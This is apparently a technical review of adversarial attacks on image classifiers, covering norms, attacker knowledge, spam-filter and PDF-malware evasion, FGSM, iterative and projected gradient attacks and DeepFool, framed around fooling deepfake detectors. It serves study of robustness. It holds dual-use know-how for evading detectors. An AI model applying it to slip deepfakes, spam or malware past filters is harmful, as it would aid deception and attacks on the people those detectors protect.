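# Adversarial examples on still images, and how far the attacks carry over to video classifiers and deepfake detectors

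## What an adversarial example is and what the attacker knows

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model mislabel it. The best-known cases are photographs. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named the phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They changed photographs so slightly that a person could hardly see the difference, and AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, then labelled a whole set of them "ostrich". Research has since extended to video and to detectors of deepfakes, which are images or videos in which software has replaced or synthesised a person's face. Anyone who wants a deepfake to pass as genuine has a reason to attack the detector.

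Most research on images uses "adversarial example" to mean an existing picture with a small change designed to cause a mistake. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) prefer a broader definition that covers any input an attacker designs to cause a mistake, whether or not the attacker started from an input the model handled correctly.

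### Images, classifiers and two kinds of gradient

A digital colour photograph is a grid of pixels with three numbers at each pixel, for red, green and blue. Many image classifiers take a grid of 224 × 224 pixels, which makes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1, which is why papers give the size of a change as a fraction such as 8/255 (about 0.031). The image is then a list of numbers, x. The attacker adds a perturbation δ, a second list of the same length, to get the attacked image x + δ, whose values must also stay between 0 and 1.

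A classifier is a function that turns this list into one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits to probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The label is the class with the highest probability. The classifier computes the logits from the pixels through many layers of arithmetic, using constants called weights that are learned in training.

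Training needs a measure of how wrong the output is, called the loss. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct class. In the example, it is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.4 if the third is. A computer works out how the loss would change with each weight, shifts the weights a little to reduce the loss, and repeats this over many images.

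An attacker uses the same method as training, but changes the image instead of the weights. The computer works out how the loss would change with each of the 150,528 pixel values, and the attacker shifts those values to increase the loss. These slopes make up the input gradient, written ∇ₓL, whereas training uses ∇_θL, the slopes with respect to the weights θ. Backpropagation computes both, so anyone who has the weights can get an input gradient with about as much computation as a training step on a single image.

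### Measuring a perturbation and searching for one

Calling a perturbation small requires a way to measure its size. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, list the three norms commonly used for this. Suppose an attacker changes a three-pixel grey picture from (0.50, 0.20, 0.80) to (0.53, 0.20, 0.76). The perturbation is then δ = (0.03, 0, −0.04).

- The ℓ0 norm counts the values that changed: 2.
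- The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary length of δ, the square root of 0.03² + 0² + 0.04²: 0.05.
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one value: 0.04.

Some researchers, including Carlini and Wagner, measure ℓ0 in colour images by counting changed pixels instead of changed channel values, so ℓ0 figures from different papers may differ by up to a factor of three.

Which changes count as small depends on the norm. Shifting every value of a 224 × 224 colour image by 8/255 gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.031 but an ℓ2 norm of about 12. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives an ℓ2 norm of 1 and an ℓ∞ norm of 1, which is the largest possible ℓ∞ norm.

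Attackers usually pose their search in one of two ways. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that produces a chosen label t, where f(x) is the label the classifier gives to x and n is the number of values in the image:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(x + δ) = t and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

The alternative is to fix a budget ε in advance and do as much damage as possible within it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this form standard, with y for the correct label:

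maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The smallest-change form gives a distance for each image, and the fixed-budget form gives the share of images on which the attack succeeds at a given ε. The fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step along the signs of the input gradient, is the simplest attempt at the fixed-budget problem. Mądry and colleagues also made the attack part of a training problem, in which the defender chooses weights that minimise the average of the highest loss the attacker can cause within the budget. Adversarial training is the practical version of this.

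No one can compute an exact solution to either problem for a large network, so every attack is an approximation. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists within the budget, but an attack may fail only because its search was poor. Carlini and Wagner therefore treat what an attack finds as an upper bound on a model's robustness.

The smallest-change problem describes a targeted attack, because the attacker wants one specific wrong label t, such as "ostrich". An untargeted attack, as in the fixed-budget formula above, succeeds with any wrong label. To aim that formula at a target, the attacker lowers the loss for t instead of raising the loss for y. Yuan, He and colleagues (2017) point out in *Adversarial Examples* that the distinction disappears when there are only two classes, since there is just one wrong label. This is the case for a deepfake detector, but the direction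 of the error still matters. An attacker may want a fake to pass as real or a genuine recording to be classified as fake, and success in one direction doesn't guarantee success in the other.

### What the attacker knows

Computing an input gradient requires the weights, and attackers often lack them. Their knowledge forms a ladder.

In a white-box attack, where the attacker knows the most, they have the model's architecture and weights. Anyone can mount such an attack on a detector whose makers publish the trained model. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, uses a stricter definition that also requires other knowledge, including of the training data. It says the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst case. An attack is adaptive if the attacker also knows which defence the target uses and designs the attack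 around it.

With less access, the attacker cannot look inside the model but can send it images and read back its scores. By changing an image slightly and watching how the score changes, the attacker can estimate the slopes that backpropagation would have supplied, though this takes many queries. In a more restricted setting, the attacker sees only the final label, "real" or "fake". Most small changes don't affect the label, so each query reveals much less, and the attacker has to search along the boundary where the label flips. NIST calls these two settings score-based and decision-based, and both are query attacks.

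In the most restricted setting, the attacker gets no answers from the target and knows only what task it performs. The attacker trains or downloads a surrogate model for the same task, uses its gradients to make adversarial examples, and tries them on the target. This transfer attack can work because models share weaknesses. Szegedy and colleagues found that many of their perturbed images also fooled networks trained on separate data.

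Biggio and Roli (2017) argue in *Wild Patterns* that even this last attacker knows something. Someone attacking an animal classifier, for example, knows that it takes pixels as input and was trained on pictures of animals, which is enough to start building a surrogate. "Black-box" usually covers any attacker with less than full knowledge, though NIST and *Wild Patterns* both use "gray-box" for partial knowledge, such as knowing the architecture but not the weights.

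### Why a norm is only a stand-in for what people see

A norm is easy to compute and to use in an optimisation problem, but it is a poor measure of how similar two images look to a person. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, showed that images can look alike when the norm of their difference is large, and look different when it is small. Slightly rotating or shifting a 32 × 32 photograph leaves it looking much the same, but in their examples this changed at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values, and at least one value changed by 0.87 or more out of a possible 1.

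To study the opposite failure, they tested people on handwritten digits. A member of the team edited digits by hand, changing about 4.5% of the pixels, to try to mislead both people and the network. Participants named 3% of these correctly, compared with 95% of the originals and 97% of digits that an ordinary attack algorithm had altered by a similar amount. So changes within the same ℓ0 budget can differ greatly in how often they make people misread an image. The hand-edited digits are an extreme case on tiny images, and they do not show that typical attacks confuse people.

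People can notice that a picture has been altered even when the change is too small to make them misread it. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, showed 330 people bird photographs at 224 × 224 pixels and asked whether each was perturbed. Participants mostly missed the smallest changes, but caught a majority from ε = 4/255 upwards and over 80% at 8/255, a budget that many papers treat as invisible. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), a study of attacks on chat models that accept images, reports much lower detection rates, with people spotting 27.4% of attacked images at a budget of 8 and 42% at 16 (both apparently out of 255).

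The two studies differ in images, attacks and instructions, so the gap has several possible causes. A second test in the 2026 study isolates the effect of the attack. Ten people saw forty images from four attacks, all with the same budget of 16, and had to pick the twenty that looked most perturbed. They picked 84% of the images from one attack and about 30% of those from two others, so even at equal ε, the pattern of the change strongly affects whether people see it.

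Some researchers limit the attacker with a learned measure instead of the norm. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses LPIPS, which compares a neural network's internal activations on the original and perturbed images and tracks human judgements of similarity fairly well. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), perturbations of 8/255 had a mean LPIPS distance of 0.067, close to the 0.074 of a two-pixel crop and resize and well above the 0.006 of a near-lossless JPEG copy.

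Attackers don't always need to hide their changes. Gilmer and colleagues describe a pirate who streams a boxing match past an automatic copyright filter to viewers who will tolerate odd cropping or a thick border. People watching a deepfake have no clean original to compare it with, so the change only has to avoid arousing suspicion. Real attackers often use cruder methods than those in the literature. NIST cites a study that found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring, with no optimisation.

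### Detectors, video classifiers and how to score an attack

A deepfake detector usually finds the face in a frame, crops a rectangle around it and resizes the crop to the classifier's input size. The classifier then gives a score for "fake". *RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) writes this last stage, for detectors of AI-generated still images, as a function f(x) between 0 and 1, and the verdict is "fake" when f(x) is at or above a threshold τ. A frame-level detector scores each frame of a video separately and combines the scores, often by averaging, while a sequence model takes several frames together as one input. An attacker who can alter only the video file has to add the perturbation before the face is cropped and resized. Resizing blends neighbouring pixels, so a perturbation computed for the final crop may not reach the classifier intact. Detectors of wholly synthetic images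 often have no face-finding stage. Eddoubi and colleagues crop their test images to 256 × 256 pixels and avoid shrinking them, because shrinking smooths away fine pixel patterns that such detectors depend on.

Video classifiers usually name the action in a clip. The simplest design runs an image classifier on each frame and combines the scores. A 3D convolutional network slides small blocks of weights across time as well as height and width, so it can respond to movement directly. A recurrent network processes the frames in order, carrying a summary forward from each to the next. A two-stream network pairs a classifier of ordinary frames with a classifier of optical flow, an estimate of how far each point has moved between frames. A transformer cuts the clip into patches and computes how much each patch should draw on every other. Sixteen colour frames at 224 × 224 pixels contain about 2.4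 million values, and the attacker can spread a perturbation over every frame or concentrate it in a few. NIST calls these dense and sparse attacks.

The simplest measure of an attack is its success rate, the share of attacked inputs that get the label the attacker wants. The rate can depend heavily on whether it counts frames or videos. If an attack flips 60 of the 100 frames in every video, it succeeds on 60% of frames, but on 100% of videos if the detector decides by majority vote. The rate also depends on whether it includes inputs that the model already got wrong, since those need no attack.

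Detector papers more often report AUC, the area under the ROC curve. The curve plots the share of fakes the detector catches against the share of real items it wrongly flags, as the threshold τ varies. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen real item. If two fakes score 0.9 and 0.4 and two real images score 0.6 and 0.1, the fake scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. An attack can push the AUC below 0.5, because the detector may score perturbed fakes lower than real images.

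AUC is calculated across all thresholds, so it doesn't show whether the one a detector uses is badly placed. On unattacked images, Eddoubi and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.68 for one published detector whose accuracy at its fixed threshold was 29%. Another detector's AUC rose from 0.46, slightly worse than chance, to 0.99 after they retrained it on images like those in the test. A low AUC under attack is therefore weak evidence of the attack's effect without the same detector's AUC on clean images.

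## 2004 to 2014: from evading spam filters to fooling deep image networks

Spammers were evading machine-learning classifiers years before anyone attacked an image network. Research on spam filters already treated an attack as an optimisation problem, in which the attacker tries to lower the filter's score for a message but can change the message only by a limited amount.

### Adding good words to spam

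Many email filters of the early 2000s used naive Bayes, which weights each word by the logarithm of how much more often it appears in spam than in legitimate mail. A word four times as common in spam gets a weight of ln 4, about 1.39, and a word four times as common in legitimate mail gets −1.39. The filter adds up the weights and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. Spammers learned to lower the total by adding words that are more common in legitimate mail than in spam.

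*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) turned this into a formal problem. Each change to a message reduces the spammer's gain by some amount, and getting the message through has a fixed value. The spammer looks for the changes that bring the total below the threshold with the smallest loss, and leaves the message alone if even that loss is greater than the value of getting through. This is a smallest-change problem with words in place of pixels. The paper also works out how a filter should respond to such a spammer.

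In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), the spammer is assumed to know every weight in the filter. A year later, Lowd and Meek called that assumption unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning* and studied attackers who have to learn about a filter by experiment. John Graham-Cumming had proposed one such experiment in 2004, in which the spammer sends thousands of messages, each with a few random words added, and notes which ones get through, though the spammer learns very little if the filter blocks them all.

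In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, also from 2005, Lowd and Meek avoided this problem by searching at the filter's boundary. The attacker takes a message that the filter accepts and changes it, one word at a time, towards one that it blocks, stopping as soon as the verdict flips. The filter only just blocks the resulting message, so any dictionary word that gets it through when added must be a good word.

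Lowd and Meek added words to spam to get it past two filters trained on about half a million Hotmail messages. When they could send test queries to the filter, 30 added words got half of the blocked spam past either one. Without test queries, the attack needed more words. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because so much spam already contained them. Words much more common in ordinary English than in spam worked better, and with the best word list for each filter, fewer than 150 got half of the blocked spam through.

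A maximum-entropy filter, which fits its weights directly to separating spam from legitimate mail, missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes but was not clearly harder to evade. Its strongest sign of legitimate mail supplied 63% of the reduction in spam score that the median blocked message needed to get through, compared with 13% for naive Bayes.

### Following the gradient

Linear filters like these give a word the same weight in every message, so one list of good words works for all spam. No single list works for a nonlinear classifier, because the effect of a change depends on the rest of the input. Some researchers thought this would protect nonlinear classifiers from evasion. According to Biggio and Roli, Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov reported in 2013 that their most aggressive evasion strategy got only 0.025% of malicious PDF files past a nonlinear detector. Šrndić and Laskov suspected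 that the nonlinearity was the reason, but they had used an attack better suited to linear classifiers.

Šrndić and Laskov then worked with Biggio, Corona and others on *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013), which presented an attack for nonlinear classifiers. The attack uses the classifier's raw score g(x), which is positive for malicious inputs and negative for legitimate ones. The gradient of g shows which changes would lower the score fastest at the current point, so it serves the same purpose as the word list. The attacker starts with a malicious input x⁰, takes a small step against the gradient, recomputes the gradient and repeats. If a step goes further than a distance d_max from x⁰, the attacker moves back to the edge of the permitted region. The search ends when g stops falling.

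The attacker tries to push g as low as the distance limit allows, which makes this a fixed-budget attack. If the attacker stopped just past the boundary, the defender could catch the input by moving the threshold slightly.

Descent can go wrong where there are no training examples, since nothing in training fixes the shape of g there. The search may stall on a flat stretch, or reach a point that a surrogate model scores as legitimate and the real target does not. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a mimicry term, which rewards the attacker for staying close to known legitimate examples x₁, …, xₙ:

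minimise g(x) − (λ/n) Σᵢ k((x − xᵢ)/h) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

The function k is large when x is close to xᵢ and shrinks with distance at a rate set by h. The constant λ controls how much this resemblance counts, and setting it to 0 gives plain descent on g.

They considered attackers with two levels of knowledge. With perfect knowledge, the attack is white-box. With limited knowledge, the attacker knows the type of classifier and the features it uses, but not its weights or training data. This attacker collects similar data, labels it using the target classifier where possible, and trains a surrogate classifier on it.

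The team first showed the attack on handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of 28 × 28 greyscale images. They attacked a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the training examples on either side. It had learned from 100 examples to tell 3s from 7s. The attacker could change the grey levels by a total of 5,000 on the 0-to-255 scale, enough to turn about 20 pixels from black to white. With λ = 0, the SVM soon labelled an altered 3 as a 7, although the image looked little like a 7. With λ = 10, the score fell more slowly and the final image looked like a mixture of the two digits.

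Malicious PDF files were the more realistic test. The detectors counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred in a file's structure. Removing a keyword can break the file, so the attacker could only add keywords. Biggio and colleagues used 500 malicious and 500 harmless files, half for training and half for testing, and set each detector to wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless files.

An attacker with perfect knowledge and not using mimicry could almost always evade the linear SVM by adding 5 to 10 keywords. The linear SVM's gradient is the same everywhere, so the attack kept adding the keyword whose weight helped most, usually "/Linearized", until its count reached the cap of 100, and then moved on to the next. Evading an SVM with a curved boundary took more keywords. An attacker with limited knowledge, using a surrogate trained on only 100 files, succeeded slightly less often than one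 with perfect knowledge.

Neural networks at first seemed much more robust. Their scores were almost flat far from the boundary, so for most malicious files the gradient was close to zero and plain descent stopped after a few steps. The mimicry term gave the search a direction to follow, and many more files got through. The networks had seemed robust largely because of a weakness in the attack. Mimicry made the attack on the linear SVM less effective, because it pulled the search away from a direct route that already worked.

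### Near-invisible changes to photographs

Szegedy and colleagues found the same kind of attack in the same year while trying to understand what image networks had learned. According to Biggio and Roli, they looked for the smallest change that would alter a network's label and expected it to affect the background or the object's shape. The changes they found were almost invisible.

The smallest-change problem is hard to solve directly, because the condition that the network must output the label t gives the search no slope to follow. As Carlini and Wagner restate the method, Szegedy and colleagues replaced the condition with a second term in the quantity to minimise:

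minimise c·‖δ‖₂² + loss(x + δ, t) subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

The first term keeps the change small, and the second makes the network more confident in t. If c is too large, the perturbation stays too small to change the label, and if c is too small, it grows larger than necessary, so the attacker solves the problem for several values of c and keeps the smallest change that works. Each solution uses a version of L-BFGS that keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1. L-BFGS is a standard optimisation algorithm that estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients.

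On AlexNet, the average root-mean-square change was 0.0065, or about 1.7 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. Biggio and colleagues had allowed their digits to change visibly, since a spammer or malware author wants to evade detection whether or not the change is small. The photographs were more surprising because people could see no reason for the new label.

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether perturbed images fooled more than one network only because the networks shared training data. They split the MNIST training set in two and trained networks on each half. Images perturbed to fool a network trained on one half still caused extra errors in a network trained on the other, though far fewer than in the network they were made for. The errors therefore could not be explained only by one network's weights or one sample of training images.

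"Intriguing properties of neural networks" suggested that adversarial examples might lie in pockets of image space that are very improbable but spread so densely that almost every image has one nearby. It compared these pockets to the rational numbers. A number picked at random from the number line is almost certain to be irrational, yet there are rational numbers as close to it as you like. The paper did not explain why training would produce such pockets.

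### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed a simpler explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They argued that networks can be vulnerable without strange pockets, because even a plain linear model is vulnerable if it has enough inputs.

A linear model's score is a weighted sum of its inputs, w·x. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. If no input may change by more than ε, the score rises most when every input moves by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign, or δ = ε·sign(w). The increase is then ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is εmn for n weights of average magnitude m.

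A 224 × 224 colour image has n = 150,528 values. If every weight has size 0.01 and the attacker changes each value by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can store, each change shifts the score by only 0.01/255, about 0.00004. With all the signs aligned, the total shift is 5.9. If the attacker picks the signs at random, the contributions mostly cancel and a typical shift is about 0.015, because random contributions grow with the square root of n. The two perturbations have the same size in every norm, but the aligned one moves the score 388 times as far as a typical random one. In a two-class model whose score is the difference between the logits, a shift of 5.9 is enough to turn 95% confidence in one class into 95% confidence in the other.

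A deep network is not linear, but its loss near an image x is roughly L(x) + ∇ₓL·δ for a small enough δ. The input gradient now plays the part of w, and the same reasoning gives the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

If the loss has slopes of 0.2, −0.5 and 0.01 with respect to three pixel values, and ε is 0.1, the attacker adds 0.1 to the first and third values and subtracts 0.1 from the second. The loss should rise by about 0.1 × (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.01) = 0.071. The third value changes as much as the others, even though it barely affects the loss, because an ℓ∞ limit applies to each value separately and changing one leaves just as much room to change the rest. The attack takes one pass of backpropagation, whereas L-BFGS needs many.

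On MNIST with ε = 0.25, this single step made a softmax classifier with no hidden layers misclassify 99.9% of the digits. A maxout network, whose hidden units each output the largest of several weighted sums, got 89.4% of the attacked digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes. Changing pixels by a quarter of the full brightness range is easy to see, but people can still read the digits because nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank paper.

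The best-known example uses a far smaller change. GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence, then "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after a change of ε = 0.007. On GoogLeNet's input scale, that is about the smallest change an 8-bit image can store. The example covers only one photograph, so it does not show how often such a small change succeeds.

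Goodfellow and colleagues had further evidence for the linear view. When they moved a digit steadily along the attack direction, the maxout network's logits changed almost linearly and the wrong label persisted over a wide range of ε, which does not fit the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets. They also tested a radial basis function network, a nonlinear model that responds only to inputs near particular points. It got 55.4% of the attacked digits wrong, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%. Averaging over several models did little to help. An attack aimed at a group of twelve maxout networks still caused 91.1% errors.

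The attack took so little computation that the researchers could generate new adversarial examples throughout training. This early form of adversarial training cut the maxout network's error rate under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%.

### Objections to the linear explanation

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, accepted that the attack works but disputed the explanation for it. They argued that the effect of an aligned perturbation grows with the number of inputs, but so does the score w·x that it has to overcome, provided the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution. The ratio between the two then stays constant, so a larger image is no easier to attack.

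They checked this by enlarging MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplies the number of inputs by about 51, and training a linear SVM at each size. To make the SVM misclassify 99% of the test digits, they needed perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. Both amount to a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel, and the attacked digits looked equally distorted at both sizes.

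This is a good argument against the claim that high dimension alone creates adversarial examples. But the comparison between aligned and random signs still explains why a network can be unaffected by random noise and fail on a designed change of the same size.

Tanay and Griffin also built a linear classification problem with no adversarial examples. The left half of every image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM learned to ignore the noise and weight the pixels in the right half equally. Changing an image along the model's gradient turned the black half grey and then white, so the attack produced a genuine member of the other class. A linear model can therefore avoid adversarial examples if its weights match the real difference between the classes.

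Their own explanation concerns where the boundary lies. Natural images occupy only a thin part of the space of possible pixel values, and in many directions they hardly vary. The geometry is similar to a flat sheet of paper with one class of points on the left, another on the right, and an upright wall separating them. Tilting the wall about the line where it meets the paper leaves every point on its original side, but the wall now leans over one class and under the other, so a point can cross it by moving a short distance off the paper.

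The tilt can be large without any visible effect on accuracy. In one of their calculations, the variance of the data is a million times smaller in one direction than in the other. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees towards the low-variance direction changes the label of only 0.2% of the points. But a point that would be at distance 1 from an untilted boundary is 0.99 away when the tilt is 9 degrees and only 0.16 away when it is 81 degrees.

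Tanay and Griffin found that overfitting produces this kind of tilt in linear SVMs. When they replaced 5% of the images in their black-and-white problem with pure noise and forced the SVM to fit every one, the boundary tilted almost as far as it could. The perturbations that fooled the SVM became barely visible and looked like fine random noise, much like the perturbation added to the panda image to fool GoogLeNet. Penalizing large weights made the SVM hard to fool again. Based on the resemblance, they hypothesized that deep networks suffer from a nonlinear version of the same problem, but they tested only linear classifiers and knew of no penalty that would have the same effect in a deep network.

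In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested the linear assumption directly on neural networks. Many networks are piecewise linear, which means that the output is an exactly linear function of the pixels within each small region of input space, and the slopes change at the region's edge. Their algorithm finds every such edge along a straight line between two images. If an image and its fast-gradient-sign version lay in the same linear region, the line between them would cross no edges.

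The lines crossed many regions. The networks were also less linear along the attack direction than along a random one. In one comparison of normally trained networks, the attack direction crossed a median of 1.36 times as many regions as a random direction over the same distance, though for a quarter of the images the ratio was 0.99 or lower.

Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledge that the linear explanation needs only a roughly constant gradient, so crossing many regions would not matter if the gradient changed little between them. They compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the path of the attack and found an average difference of more than 250%, so the linear approximation is poor even over that short distance.

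They also found that networks trained to resist attacks crossed up to five times fewer regions than ordinary ones, and so behaved more linearly. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. But it fits the formula εmn, in which the damage depends on the size of the slopes, because a linear function with small slopes is difficult to attack.

The fast gradient sign method can succeed even where the linear explanation fails, since it only needs a direction that raises the loss enough to change the label. But it computes that direction once, at the original image, and the gradient may be very different by the end of the step. An attacker can correct for this by taking smaller steps and recomputing the gradient after each one.

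## 2015 to 2017: repeated gradient steps and smallest-change attacks

Between 2015 and 2017, researchers published five white-box attacks that recompute the gradient as the image changes. The basic iterative method and projected gradient descent are designed to maximize the loss while keeping the change to the image within a fixed limit. DeepFool, the saliency map attack and the Carlini and Wagner attack search for the smallest change that produces a wrong label.

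### Many small sign steps

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, split the single step of the fast gradient sign method into many small ones. They called this the basic iterative method. Starting from x₀ = x, the attacker repeats:

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α·sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₖ, y)))

The clip function moves any pixel value more than ε from its original back to the limit and keeps all values in the valid range. If a pixel value starts at 100 on the 0-to-255 scale and ε is 8, it stays between 92 and 108. Kurakin and colleagues set the step size α to 1 and the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 steps when ε is 8. A value can therefore reach its limit in 8 steps, leaving 2 steps in which it can move back.

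They tested the method on Google's Inception v3 classifier, using 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Many of those classes are dog breeds, so an untargeted attack may only make the network mistake one breed of sled dog for another. They therefore added a targeted version, which takes steps that reduce the loss for the class the network considers least likely.

With a budget (ε) of only 2, the single-step attack halved the classifier's accuracy. Larger steps lowered it little further until ε passed 32. Accuracy fell almost to zero at an ε of 128, but by then people could not recognise the pictures either. The basic iterative method was more effective than the single step when ε was below 48, and the least-likely-class version made the network misclassify most images even when ε was small.

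### Projected gradient descent

Mądry and colleagues used a close relative of this attack, projected gradient descent, which is a standard method for optimisation under constraints:

1. Start at a random point within the budget around x.
2. Take a step of size α that raises the loss.
3. If the step has left the permitted region, project back, which means moving to the nearest point inside it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

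With an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker steps along the signs of the gradient, and the projection is the same clipping as before. *Towards Sharper First-Order Adversary with Quantized Gradients* (2020) points out that the method then differs from the basic iterative one in its random start. With an ℓ2 budget, the attacker usually steps along the gradient itself and shrinks δ to length ε whenever it grows longer than ε.

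A random start lets the attacker run the search many times and keep the best result. The loss has many local peaks within the budget, and repeated runs also show whether the search tends to get stuck at a poor one. Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random points around each of five images, continuing each run until the loss levelled off. The peaks they found were about as far apart as random points in the region, but their heights were nearly the same, so one run was almost as good as another.

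From this they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients will find a much higher loss than projected gradient descent does. They called projected gradient descent a universal "first-order adversary", meaning that it uses slopes but not curvature. If they were right, a network that withstands this attack should withstand every other gradient attack with the same budget, so this was the natural attack to use in adversarial training. The experiment doesn't prove the conjecture, since all 100,000 runs could have missed a much higher peak. They argued that such a peak would matter less if attackers could not find it either, much as cryptographers consider only attackers with limited computing power.

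### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (*DeepFool*, 2015) wanted to measure how far each image is from the nearest wrong label, so they could compare the robustness of different classifiers. L-BFGS could estimate this distance, but took several seconds even for a small image.

The distance is easy to calculate for a linear classifier with two classes, whose label depends on the sign of f(x) = w·x + b. The shortest way to the boundary is straight along w:

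δ = −f(x)·w / ‖w‖₂²

For a linear classifier f(x) = wᵀx + b, the smallest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary has length |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂. A deep network has a curved boundary, so DeepFool replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current image, moves to the boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. The search can end exactly on the boundary, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiplied the total perturbation by 1.02 to push the image across.

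With more than two classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to the boundary with each wrong class and moves the image towards the nearest one. Suppose a network labels an image as a 7. The logit for 9 is 2 lower than the logit for 7, and the gap closes at a rate of 4 per unit of distance, so the boundary with 9 is about 0.5 away. The logit for 1 is 3 lower, but that gap closes at a rate of 10, so the boundary with 1 is only about 0.3 away. DeepFool therefore moves the image towards 1, even though the network gives 9 a higher probability.

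The search usually took fewer than three rounds. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 (a set of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes), it was over 30 times faster than L-BFGS and found slightly smaller perturbations. On GoogLeNet, the ℓ2 norm of its perturbations averaged 0.19% of the image's, compared with 4.7% for the fast gradient sign method.

That last comparison overstates DeepFool's advantage, because the fast gradient sign method isn't designed to keep the ℓ2 norm small, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave it one ε for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them. They also made an ℓ∞ version of DeepFool, which replaces the step above with −f(x)·sign(w) / ‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Measured in ℓ∞ on four small networks, this version's perturbations were about two to three times smaller than those of the fast gradient sign method.

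The DeepFool paper also showed that a weak attack can mislead a defender about a network's robustness. A CIFAR-10 network was given extra training on fast-gradient-sign examples, and its robustness was measured with both attacks after each pass through the data. The fast gradient sign method missed an initial loss of robustness that DeepFool detected, and it exaggerated the later improvement.

DeepFool isn't guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation, because at each round it moves toward whichever boundary appears nearest. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) notes that the attack also can't target a chosen label.

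### A two-pixel example

A classifier with two pixels is enough to show how these attacks differ. Suppose it computes the score

s = 2.4x₁ + 0.7x₂ − 1.3

and labels the image "fake" if s is positive and "real" if it is negative. The image (0.5, 0.5) has a score of 0.25, so the label is "fake". The attacker wants to bring the score below zero.

One sign step with ε = 0.1 uses only the signs of the weights. Both weights are positive, so the attacker subtracts 0.1 from each pixel, and the score falls by 0.1 × (2.4 + 0.7) = 0.31.

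With the same budget and steps of 0.04, projected gradient descent starts at a random point, here δ = (0.05, −0.02). It moves to (0.01, −0.06), then (−0.03, −0.10), then (−0.07, −0.10) after clipping, and finally (−0.10, −0.10), where it stays.

The length of w is √(2.4² + 0.7²) = 2.5, so the smallest ℓ2 change is δ = −0.25 × (2.4, 0.7) / 6.25 = (−0.096, −0.028).

| Attack | δ | ℓ∞ norm | ℓ2 norm | New score |
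|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sign step | (−0.1, −0.1) | 0.1 | 0.141 | −0.06 |
| Projected steps | (−0.1, −0.1) | 0.1 | 0.141 | −0.06 |
| Smallest ℓ2 change | (−0.096, −0.028) | 0.096 | 0.1 | 0 |

The smallest ℓ2 change mostly alters the first pixel, because that pixel affects the score more. This change puts the image exactly on the boundary, and multiplying the change by 1.02 gives a score of −0.005. The smallest ℓ∞ change lowers both pixels by 0.25/3.1, about 0.081.

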